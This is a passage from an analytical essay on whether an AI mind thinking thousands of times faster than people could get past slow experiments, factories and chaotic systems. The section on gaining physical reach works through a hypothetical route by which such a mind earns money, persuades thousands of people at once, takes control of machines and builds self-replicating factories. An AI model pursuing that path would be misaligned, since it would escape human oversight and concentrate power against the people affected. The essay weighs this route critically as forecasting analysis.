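A mind that already knows the relevant laws could try to calculate what an experiment would show. *Think Twice* predicts that very fast minds will learn this way, by checking a model against reality once and then running it millions of times faster than the real process. Engineers do something similar when they design a bridge by calculation instead of building and testing several.

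For many problems in chemistry, however, exact calculation is hopeless. A formula unit of table salt has 28 electrons, and each one affects all the others. If a computer represents space as a grid with only ten points in each direction, every electron has 1,000 possible positions. Describing all 28 together then takes 1,000^28 (10^84) numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

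Physicists therefore use approximations, but the more accurate ones can still be very slow. In one accurate method, the computing time rises with the fourth power of the number of electrons. If 100 electrons take 100 minutes, 1,000 take about two years and 10,000 take 19,000 years. Faster methods are often too inaccurate to give a final answer, but researchers can still use them to rule out most of a long list of materials before testing the rest in a laboratory.

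Thinking faster doesn't make these calculations run faster unless the mind also has faster computers. At s = 10,000, the mind would wait 190 subjective years for a calculation that takes a supercomputer a week. It could spend that time looking for a better approximation, but there may not be one that is both quick and accurate enough.

A simulation also can't contain a fact that nobody has put into it or derived from what is already there. If a drug damages the liver through a reaction that biologists haven't discovered, a simulated liver without that reaction will look healthy. Comparing the simulation with real patients could reveal the error, but that would take as long as the damage takes to appear.

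### Rereading old data

AlphaFold, a program from the AI company Google DeepMind, is probably the best-known case of a computer replacing slow experiments. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, which can take months or years to find in a laboratory. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. By 2022, DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. One part of the scenario Kelly dismissed in 2008 has therefore largely come true.

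But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures in a public database, which laboratories had measured over several decades. If each structure took only a month to measure, the total would be about 14,000 years of laboratory work. Without the database, a fast mind would have had nothing comparable to learn from. AlphaFold is also a specialized program, so its success is evidence that old data can contain new answers, but not that a sped-up person would find them.

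Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) agrees with Kelly that a computer can't learn from data that doesn't exist, but expects an AI to find many new insights in published research, because no human can read it all. For example, a drug that failed against one disease might work against another, or someone in one field might already have solved a mathematical problem that is holding up another field.

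In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson found a possible treatment for Raynaud's syndrome, a condition that restricts blood flow to the fingers, by reading published papers. Some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others reported that people with Raynaud's have unusually viscous blood, so he suggested treating them with fish oil. Confirming the idea still required a trial in patients, and the results of a small one were not published until 1989. It found that fish oil helped people with one form of the condition.

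Speed would be a large advantage in this kind of work. If there were 100 million papers and each took an hour to read, one person reading without a break would need more than 11,000 years to read them all. A mind at s = 10,000 would need about 14 months.

People have sometimes taken a very long time to use what they already had. *Think Twice* notes that the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight was in 1783. It also describes a study in which about half the participants recognized Napoleon from a picture of only 42 pixels, because they already knew his face. That many pixels would be of little use for drawing a stranger, so small amounts of data are most useful to a mind that already knows the possibilities.

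### When parallel trials help

Running experiments at the same time can save a lot of waiting if someone can list the options in advance. *Think Twice* describes a machine that tests 1,536 compounds at once. Suppose exactly one of them kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a day. Testing them one at a time would take about two years on average, while the machine would find the right one in a day. Parallel tests also help when results are noisy, since averaging 100 independent repeats cuts the random error to a tenth.

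The benefit is much smaller when each experiment depends on the last. Suppose a chemist needs a ten-step process and has ten options for each step, only one of which works. A test shows whether a step works only if every earlier step is right, and each round of tests takes a month. In each round, the chemist can test the options for one step or every combination of options for several steps.

| Steps tested together | Tests per round | Rounds | Calendar time |
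|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 months |
| 2 | 100 | 5 | 5 months |
| 5 | 100,000 | 2 | 2 months |
| 10 | 10 billion | 1 | 1 month |

A machine that runs 1,536 tests at once could try three steps together and finish in four rounds. A thousand of these machines could try six steps together and finish in two rounds, which would only halve the time. The chemist would need about 6.5 million machines to finish in a single round.

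The table assumes that the chemist can list every option at the start. If the options for the fourth step depend on what the third step produces, the chemist can't prepare the later tests in advance, and the project takes ten rounds no matter how many machines there are. Breeding works the same way. Ten generations of mice take about two years, and adding cages doesn't shorten that time.

### Automated laboratories

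Automated laboratories, often called self-driving laboratories, combine faster planning with parallel tests. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes their basic cycle. Software uses the results so far to choose the next experiments, turns them into instructions for machines to carry out, and updates its model with the new results.

In early 2026, OpenAI published results from connecting its GPT-5 model to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to make proteins more cheaply using the contents of cells, without growing whole cells. The system tested more than 36,000 different reactions in six rounds, each building on the earlier results. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the system reduced the cost per gram of protein by 40% compared with the best previous method, and produced 27% more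 protein per litre.

The work took six months, according to R&D World, so each round took about a month on average. A mind at s = 10,000 would wait about 830 subjective years between sets of results. Reactions of this kind normally take hours, so most of the month probably went to other things, such as preparing materials and scheduling the machines. A fast mind running the laboratory might be able to cut some of that time.

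Most of the gain seems to have come from automation and scale. Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, an investment firm's summary of an interview with Ginkgo's Jason Kelly, credits the result to running experiments around the clock and sharing data across a hundred parallel hypotheses rather than to being smarter than scientists. Ginkgo has an interest in promoting its laboratories, but the system ran about 6,000 reactions per round, which fits this explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* says the project has significant limitations and contrasts biology with mathematics, where calculation alone can verify an idea.

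Other automated experiments have much shorter cycles. In 2025 Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University described a laboratory that makes tiny semiconductor crystals in a continuous flow of chemicals. It takes a reading every half second instead of waiting up to an hour for each experiment to finish, and the group reported collecting at least ten times as much data. At s = 10,000, half a second is 83 subjective minutes, which is still a long wait between readings but far shorter than 830 years.

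Checking results can take much longer than running the experiments, as it did with A-Lab, an automated laboratory for making inorganic materials. Its creators reported in 2023 that it had produced dozens of new materials in 17 days, but other chemists questioned whether it had identified them correctly. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), an author correction in January 2026, more than two years after the original paper, revised the claims about both novelty and synthesis outcomes. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) concludes that physical experiments make independent checks more necessary, because someone still has to interpret the results. A fast mind could run into the same problem if it trusted its instruments too readily.

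None of these systems does science without people. *Embodied Science Agents* (2026) still calls fully autonomous laboratories a grand challenge. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* says language models have completed parts of the experimental cycle using a limited set of equipment, sometimes following a workflow that experts designed.

A test by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency removed almost all the waiting for equipment. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth. AI systems had up to 24 hours to discover the rules with simulated instruments. In the best of three attempts, GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the physics, ecology and genetics worlds, neither model found more than three of the five. The scoring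 ignored incorrect rules, which made the test easier.

Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months, so newer models may already do better. But these models missed some of the rules even though their instruments didn't require waiting for slow cells, deliveries or factories. They might have found the missing rules by choosing better experiments or interpreting the results better, and faster thinking doesn't automatically improve either skill.

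## How a fast mind could gain physical reach

A mind held up by slow laboratories and factories could try to replace them. It would need money, then people to work for it, then control of existing machines, and eventually better machines of its own. People who think speed would be enough often answer the bottleneck objection this way. They argue that today's delays come from today's equipment, and that a fast mind wouldn't face them for long.

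The plan is possible in principle, because anyone with a computer can order materials, hire staff and operate some machines remotely. But every stage takes calendar time, and at several stages a larger workforce or greater ability would help more than faster thinking.

### Earning money

A fast mind could begin with work that people already do remotely, such as translation or programming. Suppose clients pay $30 for work that would take a person an hour. A mind that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person could earn up to $30,000 per calendar hour, or about $263 million a year if it never rested.

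To earn that much, the mind would need enough orders to keep a thousand people busy day and night. Clients would also take time to choose a supplier, check the work and pay for it. The mind could instead write software and sell it many times over, but in the app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, the number of apps grew while usage did not. Demand would probably limit the mind's income long before its thinking speed did.

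Speed also costs money. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a future society of brain emulations, or ems, and estimates that the cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed, probably up to at least a million times human speed. In ordinary remote work, an em at s = 1,000 would then earn no more per dollar of hardware than a thousand ems at human speed. Hanson, an economist, expects competition to push almost all wages down to within about a factor of four of what the hardware costs. A fast mind could charge more if the work were urgent and couldn't be divided, or if it had no competitors.

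### A thousand conversations at once

With money, the mind could hire people to act for it. One reader who replied to Critch's film analogy argued that a very fast mind of human ability could talk to thousands of people at once and give each its full attention. If it failed to impress someone, it could hang up and call someone else. The reader thought this might be enough to organize some kind of revolution.

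The number of conversations depends on how long each side takes. Suppose a person would need w seconds to read a message and compose a good reply, and the listener then takes h seconds to answer. The mind does its part in w/s seconds and is free until the answer arrives, so it can keep up

1 + s × h/w

conversations. If both sides would take equally long at human speed, that is 1,001 conversations at s = 1,000 and 10,001 at s = 10,000. If listeners answer in a third of the time that a good reply takes, the numbers fall to 334 and 3,334. A thousand conversations at a time, each lasting 14 minutes, come to about 103,000 a day, so the mind could speak to a million people in ten days.

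It could also prepare each reply unusually well. The same reader pointed out that it could consider every sentence from several angles and look things up while seeming to answer immediately. At s = 1,000, a two-second pause gives it 33 minutes to prepare.

But every listener answers at human speed. Someone who needs a week to decide whether to take a job will need a week however well the mind words the offer. If ten people have to act one after another and each takes a day, the mind waits ten days, or 27 subjective years at s = 1,000. Talking to thousands of people at once helps most when they can act independently, as when a thousand contractors each make a separate part. Another reader objected that a world-ending revolt depended on too many people to be a convincing example.

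A fast mind would get its reach from the number of conversations it could hold, and a thousand copies of a mind running at human speed could hold the same conversations. A single fast mind would have the advantage of knowing what it had said to everyone without passing on notes.

### Out-persuading experts

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people to test how well AI systems can change people's minds. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy out of 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

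The AI systems were more persuasive than every group of people they competed with. In the first experiment they shifted opinions 8.2 points further than randomly chosen members of the public did. They also beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours researching them and could win up to £1,000.

The second experiment comes closest to testing speed. The AI systems normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI systems wait about 92 seconds and keep their replies to about 55 words. The debaters had by then spent eight hours practising with a coaching tool. The unrestricted systems led them by 4.1 points, while the restricted ones had no lead.

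This suggests that the AI systems won by delivering more material rather than by choosing better words. Under the restrictions, they made an average of about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. The accuracy of the claims seemed to matter little. But the experiment changed delay and length together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The delay also postponed the AI systems' messages without slowing their thinking, so the experiment tests the effect of communication speed, and only indirectly that of thinking speed.

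Very high speeds may add little to this advantage. At the debaters' pace, writing 294 words would take nearly nine minutes. A mind at s = 10 that also wrote ten times as fast would need 52 seconds, and a typical reader needs over a minute to read that much. Since the reader would already be slower than the mind, extra speed would mainly let the mind talk to more people.

Persuasion also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The fourth experiment measured action rather than opinion by inviting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

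Giving away part of a pound is much easier than working for a stranger for months. The participants had also agreed to take part in a paid study, and few people may otherwise give 14 minutes to a stranger who writes to them. For long projects, a mind would probably get more reliable help by paying people than by persuading them to help.

### Running existing machines

A fast mind could hire people to operate machines, but it might prefer to control the machines itself. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning, real-time control and predictions about how objects move.

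In his view, the hardware has long been good enough. Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so programmers had to specify every movement in advance. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled manipulators since the late 1940s. Machines have lacked cheap and competent control, which depends on the quality of the mind rather than its speed. Present AI systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, which is encouraging but a long way from running a factory.

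Speed would let one mind control more machines at once. If operating a robot arm takes a person's full attention, a mind thinking 1,000 times as fast (s = 1,000) could operate about a thousand arms, provided that signals reached them quickly enough. Each arm would still move at its usual speed.

The mind would also have to obtain the machines. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in about six weeks, which is 114 subjective years for a mind at s = 1,000. With the maximum income from the earlier example, the mind could buy one robot an hour, or 8,760 a year, if it could find them. Few autonomous robots exist today, and the machine tools for making more are scarce. Binder thinks production could reach tens of millions of robots within a few years, but only with investment from the whole economy. A single mind competing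 for the same tools would need far more money than a thousand remote jobs could bring in.

### Smaller and faster machines

Smaller actuators respond sooner, so a fast mind might want very small ones. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined an assembler, a machine smaller than a living cell that would build objects a few atoms at a time. He calculated that its arm would be about 50 million times shorter than a human arm, so it could move back and forth about 50 million times as fast (quoted in Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004).

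The arm gains this advantage because it has less distance to cover. A part moving at one metre per second takes a second to travel a metre but only a billionth of a second to travel a billionth of a metre. *Scaling of Classical Mechanical Systems*, a university teaching page, gives the general rule from Drexler's later book *Nanosystems* (1992): as machines shrink, their parts move at the same speed, so the time for each movement falls in proportion to the machine's length.

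Drexler assumed that an assembler would add a million atoms per second, which is slow for an arm that small. An assembler made of a billion atoms could then copy itself in 1,000 seconds. In ten hours, one assembler would become more than 68 billion through 36 doublings. A mind at s = 1,000 would experience only 11.6 days between doublings, so it would no longer have to wait subjective centuries for the physical world.

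Nobody has built such a machine. The rules behind the calculation come from much larger machines and don't hold at the scale of atoms. Taken literally, they predict that a part that lasts a year at ordinary size would wear out in about 30 milliseconds at a billionth of that size, although friction works differently at such small scales. The first assemblers might also take a long time to make. Freitas and Merkle explain that early assembly would be very slow because large instruments might have to move and turn to place each tiny part.

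The gain is also limited for large objects. Drexler writes in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* that machinery about a millionth of the usual size could process about a million times as much material per kilogram of equipment. But a factory for large products would have to join small parts into bigger and bigger ones, and the last steps would take about as long as final assembly does in an ordinary factory.

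In a design by Merkle, larger systems take longer to copy themselves. Each cube-shaped unit is supplied by four units that are half as wide and work twice as fast. Adding a stage twice as wide makes the system eight times as heavy but only quadruples its output, so it takes twice as long to produce its own mass. By this rule, as Freitas and Merkle describe it, a system a million times heavier takes a hundred times as long to copy itself. Even with such limits, according to a 1999 review on Slashdot, *Nanosystems* lists building a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours) among the things that appear physically possible.

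Small machines would suit a fast mind. Hanson estimates that the natural body for an em (an emulated human brain) running 1,000 times faster than a human would be about a millimetre tall. But Drexler's assembler follows instructions stored on a tape, so it would work just as quickly for a slow mind. Thinking faster would help mainly with designing the assembler, and only as far as the necessary chemistry was already known or the mind could simulate it accurately.

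### Factories that build factories

Ordinary factories could also multiply if robots did all the work, including building more robots. Forethought, a research organization, uses the term "industrial explosion" for the growth that could follow. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide it into three phases. First AI directs human workers, then autonomous machines copy themselves, and finally manufacturing becomes precise to the atom. Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that the first phase could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. They thought that in the second phase, machines using existing technology could copy themselves about once a year.

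Binder reached a similar figure using US government tables that show what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. The tables can be used to calculate how much steel, electricity and equipment the whole system needs to expand. If machines replaced all human labour and the economy reinvested everything it produced, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. If it reinvested half, output would double every 20 months.

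The present economy grows much more slowly because it can't manufacture workers. Extra factories would have no one to run them, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Robots would remove this limit. Even if people still had to do one task in 20, Binder argues, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people.

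The start would be slower. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, because power stations already make up a large part of the economy and are expensive to build.

Hanson expects an economy of ems to double every few weeks. He bases this partly on how long factories take to produce their own mass, and partly on a historical trend. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* puts the doubling time of the human economy at about 250,000 years under foraging, 1,000 years under farming and 15 years under industry. Three periods are very little evidence for how fast a fourth would grow. His estimate is shorter than Binder's, probably because a factory can produce its own mass much sooner than an economy can expand its mines, power stations and buildings.

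| Growth process | Doubling time | Subjective time at s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's economy (Hanson) | 15 years | 15,000 years |
| Electricity at the start of automation (Binder) | 4 years | 4,000 years |
| Automated economy, half of output reinvested (Binder) | 20 months | 1,700 years |
| Automated economy, all output reinvested (Binder) | 1 year | 1,000 years |
| Em economy, taking "a few weeks" as three (Hanson) | 3 weeks | 58 years |
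| Fastest growth that Davidson and MacAskill discuss | 1 week | 19 years |
| Drexler's assembler | 1,000 seconds | 11.6 days |

These differences matter a great deal to a mind that starts small. Growing a millionfold takes 20 doublings, which is 20 years at one doubling a year but less than five months at one a week.

These estimates barely depend on thinking speed. Binder assumes only that AI can do human work at a competitive cost, and allows for no new technology. Hanson calls it a myth that faster minds would greatly increase growth. In his account, growth accelerates mainly because factories can make workers as quickly as other equipment.

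Manufacturers improve their methods as they gain experience, so a mind that learned more from the same experience could shorten the doubling time. Suppose people had to build 100 billion robots before they learned how to double the number every month. A mind that learned ten times as much from each robot would need to build only 10 billion, and would get there 3.3 doublings sooner. This is an advantage in quality of thinking rather than speed, though a fast mind might gain some of it by studying each robot's performance for longer.

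### Ways around the slow steps

Amodei draws on biology to support his view that intelligence can overcome many bottlenecks in the long run. He thinks more than half of the field's progress comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new tool or measuring technique. Scientists could have made some of these discoveries much earlier. They had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei argues that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

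A mind at s = 1,000 could do twenty-five years of thinking in about nine days. But researchers needed some of those twenty-five years for experiments that showed what CRISPR does in bacteria, and thinking faster wouldn't have given them the results. Amodei's estimate is also about the number and talent of researchers, so it doesn't show what one ordinary researcher could do with more time.

How much finding ways around a bottleneck helps depends on whether each improvement makes the next one quicker. Suppose a project needs ten prototypes, one after another, and each takes a month to build and test. A mind that designs them almost instantly still waits ten months. If each prototype is a better tool that cuts the next one's building time by 30%, the total wait falls to

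1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7⁹ ≈ 3.2 months

and even an unlimited number of prototypes would take only 3.3 months. If the tools don't improve the building process, the wait stays at ten. A faster mind could search for improvements in less calendar time, but it couldn't make them exist.

Critics of Amodei think he underrates how quickly intelligence could overcome its limits. In a footnote, he accepts that powerful AI will probably help create even more powerful AI, but he expects diminishing returns to make the effect smaller than people might imagine. One reader objected that this amounts to analysing people who think 100 times faster, when AI could also be far smarter and more numerous. The reader also saw nothing to suggest that progress will stop at the level of the best humans. This is a reasonable criticism of a forecast about AI in general, but it doesn't strengthen the case for speed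 alone, because it relies on the other advantages.

*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, suggests a way to make such disagreements more precise. It responds to claims such as Ajeya Cotra's that a fast-growing population of superhuman AI agents will probably develop technologies like molecular machines or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI considers it quite plausible that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research, but says hardly anyone has worked out how difficult these technologies would be to build.

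It proposes defining one technology exactly, stating how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and which actuators they can use, and then estimating how long they would need to build it. This doesn't require anyone to predict what a superintelligence would think of. If a billion AI workers as good as the best human experts could build something in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too.

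Such estimates have sometimes worked well. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples and that the record might look much worse if all the failures were visible. Showing that a design is physically possible is also easier than predicting when someone will build it.

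Epoch AI could think of only one public example that combined this kind of engineering with explicit assumptions about AI, an earlier study by Binder. Binder found that a simple solar power system built by abundant robot labour could double in size within weeks. Epoch AI wants future studies to vary their assumptions about AI, for instance by comparing workers at human speed with workers a hundred times faster. If ability, numbers and equipment stayed the same, any difference in completion dates would be due to speed alone.

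## Predicting and steering slow systems

Even a mind with its own factories would have to decide what to do with them, and long plans depend on forecasts. Extra thinking time greatly improves some forecasts, but if the world changes slowly, a fast mind soon runs out of new information to think about. At s = 1,000, it has nearly three subjective years between daily reports, and it may learn all it can from each one within a subjective week. If the world changes unpredictably, which is part of what Amodei means by intrinsic complexity, the outcome may depend on details too small for anyone to measure.

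### The prediction horizon

Heninger (2023) calculated in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table. If a player knew the position to within the width of an atom, after 12 bounces the uncertainty would be as large as a disk.

Systems are chaotic when small errors in describing them grow exponentially in this way. Suppose the initial error is δ and it grows at the rate γ, so that after a time t it has reached δ × e^(γt). If Δ is the largest error that a useful forecast can contain, the forecast stops being useful after a time

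T = (1/γ) × ln(Δ/δ)

This is the prediction horizon, and 1/γ is the time an error takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

Because of the logarithm, even enormous improvements in measurement extend the horizon only slightly. Making δ a million times smaller adds about 14 of these error-growth times (ln 1,000,000 ≈ 14). In pinball, that is between eight and nine more bounces.

The speedup factor s doesn't appear in the formula. A faster mind could finish its forecast sooner, but without better instruments it would start from the same initial error δ. It could get a little more out of its existing instruments, for example by averaging 10,000 independent readings, which cuts the random error to a hundredth and extends the forecast by 4.6 error-growth times. It might also misjudge its own limits, since *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) argues that no algorithm can, in general, compute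 its own maximum prediction horizon.

### Two weeks of weather

Weather is the standard example of a chaotic system. Detailed simulations predict it well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on past weather in the same place, according to Heninger and Johnson (2023) in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts.

In slides for a climate science meeting, Hakim (2025) summarizes an experiment that cut the error in the starting conditions by up to 90%. This gave a forecast limit of about 17 days, five more than the leading European model. If a tenfold cut adds five days, the error-growth time is about 2.2 days, and by the formula a millionfold cut would add 30 days.

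The real gain would be much smaller, because small errors grow faster than large ones. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains that errors in the position of a large storm system double about every three days, while errors in single clouds double sooner and errors in the eddies inside them sooner still. Suppose a model can forecast seven days ahead, and each halving of the smallest detail it represents adds half as many days as the one before. Its range is then

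7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … = 14 days

however fine the detail becomes. Palmer notes that nobody has proved that the equations of fluid motion have this property. But Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found the same pattern in a physics-based model. Its range grew steadily until they had cut the starting error to about a tenth of today's, then levelled off at 12 or 13 days. (The exact limit depends on how much error counts as too much.)

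Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, dispute the two-week limit. They adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecasts matched the actual weather in 2020. This cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and the forecasts for one standard measure remained useful for 27.5 days. The method is limited by its need for data on the later weather, not by computing time, since each adjustment took about four hours on one chip. A mind that thought a million times faster could try far more starting conditions, but it couldn't tell which was right until the weather arrived.

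Some of the improvement came from correcting GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to a second AI model, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Selz and Craig tested six AI weather models, including GraphCast, and none reproduced the rapid growth of tiny errors in a physically consistent way. Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts matched real weather, which suggests that small errors affect large weather patterns less than most meteorologists believe. If they are right, the limit on weather forecasting is still only about a month, roughly twice the usual estimate.

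Near the limit, forecasters can still usefully predict odds. They typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions and see how far the results spread. Palmer describes aid agencies that send supplies ahead of a storm once its probability passes a preset level. A fast mind could similarly prepare for many outcomes without knowing which would happen.

### Long plans in a noisy world

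In 2022 the computer scientists Barak and Edelman applied similar reasoning to strategy in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They argue that skill in processing information brings diminishing returns as plans reach further ahead. A sophisticated forecaster beats a rule of thumb over medium time spans, but neither can predict much over long ones. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer or that nobody can, and to work on those in between.

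Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to be a much better engineer than a person but not a much better chief executive. They also doubt that an AI pursuing a long-term plan would have a large advantage over people, who would have AI tools for all their short-term work.

Their evidence includes the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests. Future doctors averaged 7.4, lawyers and judges 6.8, members of parliament 6.4 and mayors 6.2, which might mean that jobs with longer horizons need less of the ability these tests measure. But heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored 6.7, almost the same as lawyers and judges, while heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees scored 5.8. If long horizons and large numbers of people made this ability less useful, the heads of the larger companies should probably have scored lower. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023)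 adds that employers may accept somewhat lower scores in exchange for other qualities, such as charisma.

AI Impacts also objects that good rules of thumb for a chaotic system are hard to find. On this view, Barak and Edelman have shown that an AI's advantage may be smaller than people expect, but not that it is close to zero. One reader of their essay pointed out that an AI needs only one long-term plan that works. Another replied that scientists often pursue distant goals, while many companies plan only for the next quarter. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits prediction but denies that this would stop a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity.

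These replies work well for a mind with better judgement, which might notice a rule of thumb that everyone else had missed. They help less if the mind is only faster, because Barak and Edelman expect diminishing returns from spending more time on the same information. Their argument also has little force against short plans. Breaking into a computer system may take an afternoon, and much of what the break-in depends on will not change in that time.

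### Whether societies are chaotic

The comparison with weather holds only if small differences in a society grow instead of dying out. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds that both can happen at every scale, from single neurons to whole societies. Among groups of people, the clearest evidence of chaos comes from road traffic. The evidence from financial markets is weaker, because chaos is hard to distinguish from noise, and traders who discovered a pattern would exploit it until it disappeared.

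Where brain activity is chaotic, small errors in predicting it typically grow in less than a second. If someone's behaviour depends on this activity, even a nearly perfect copy of their brain would soon fail to predict what they do. A mind would therefore find it hard to rehearse a conversation on a simulated person and then repeat it word for word with the real one.

But plans rarely need that much detail. A clerk who has arrived at nine every day this year will probably arrive at nine tomorrow. Chance differences between people also tend to cancel out in large groups. If each of a million people independently has a 2% chance of answering an advertisement, the number of answers will almost certainly be within 500 of 20,000.

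Accidents cancel out less when people copy one another. In 2006 the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts reported an experiment in which more than 14,000 people could download 48 little-known songs. The researchers divided some participants among eight separate groups and showed them how often others in their group had downloaded each song. One song came first in one group and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the results for the rest varied widely.

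The experiment shows that early accidents can have large effects, though it doesn't prove that taste in music is mathematically chaotic. To pick the winner in a particular group, a mind might do better to watch the first downloads and add some of its own than to keep studying the songs.

### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments test how well people and AI systems predict real events. In Tetlock's early studies, experts' political forecasts about five years ahead were little better than chance. In a later tournament, the best participants, known as superforecasters, were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary participants were 100 days ahead. Skill therefore about tripled the useful range of a forecast, though still to less than a year.

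ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares forecasts by language models and people. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. In October 2025, after adjustment for question difficulty, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101. The institute estimated that models would catch up in late 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. In the summer of 2025, an AI system from Mantic finished eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with several hundred entrants.

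AI systems have improved since then, so these results may understate what the latest ones can do. But the systems of 2025 already read and wrote much faster than people, and the best human forecasters still beat them, so speed had not made up for whatever else they lacked. Most tournament questions also resolve within months, so the results are weak evidence about plans that take years.

Nobody knows how much better than superforecasters a forecaster could be. Some of their remaining error may come from chance events that no amount of thought could predict. If every question were about an event with a true 10% chance of happening, a forecaster who always gave the right probability would still have an average Brier score of 0.09.

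### Steering without foresight

A pinball player only has to react when the ball comes near the flippers, not predict 12 bounces. AI Impacts suggests that an AI could beat people at pinball by reacting faster, or by hitting the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* argues more generally that the more control an actor has over events, the less it needs accurate long-range forecasts.

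Steering of this kind relies on feedback, which means measuring what has happened, making a correction and measuring again. Nobody can predict when the next large earthquake will strike Japan, but the country's warning system detects an earthquake as it begins, and Sandberg notes that it can stop trains before the shaking reaches them.

Sandberg uses the term "cybernetic feedback shift" for the sudden change in behaviour when a controller becomes fast enough to hold a system steady. A slower controller acts on old information and overcorrects. Suppose a boat is 10 metres to the right of its course. Each time the helmsman looks, he sets the boat moving back at a speed that would halve the error in one minute, and keeps that speed until he looks again.

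| Time between looks | Distance from course at each look, in metres |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 right, 5 right, 2.5 right, 1.3 right |
| 3 minutes | 10 right, 5 left, 2.5 right, 1.3 left |
| 4 minutes | 10 right, 10 left, 10 right, 10 left |
| 5 minutes | 10 right, 15 left, 22.5 right, 33.8 left |

If the helmsman looks more often than every four minutes, the boat settles on its course, and if he looks less often, it swings further away each time. He could look every five minutes and steer a fifth as hard, which would halve the error at each look. But the boat would take five times as long to recover as it does when he looks every minute, and a strong current might carry it onto the rocks first.

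Some machines need rapid corrections to stay under control. The X-29, an experimental American jet of the 1980s, was so unstable that its computers made up to 40 corrections a second. A person takes about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see. At s = 10, that would fall to 25 milliseconds, or 40 reactions a second, if their eyes and hands sped up too.

Controlling a chaotic system takes more than speed. According to AI Impacts, the controller has to correct each error before it grows too large, using the same kind of influence as the disturbances. Steering the weather by seeding clouds would require adjusting the seeding every day. Complete control of a brain would require more than one correction per second, some of them at microscopic points inside it. A fast mind that can only talk to people can't make those internal corrections, though it can still use feedback by listening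 to each answer before choosing its next sentence.

### How often to measure

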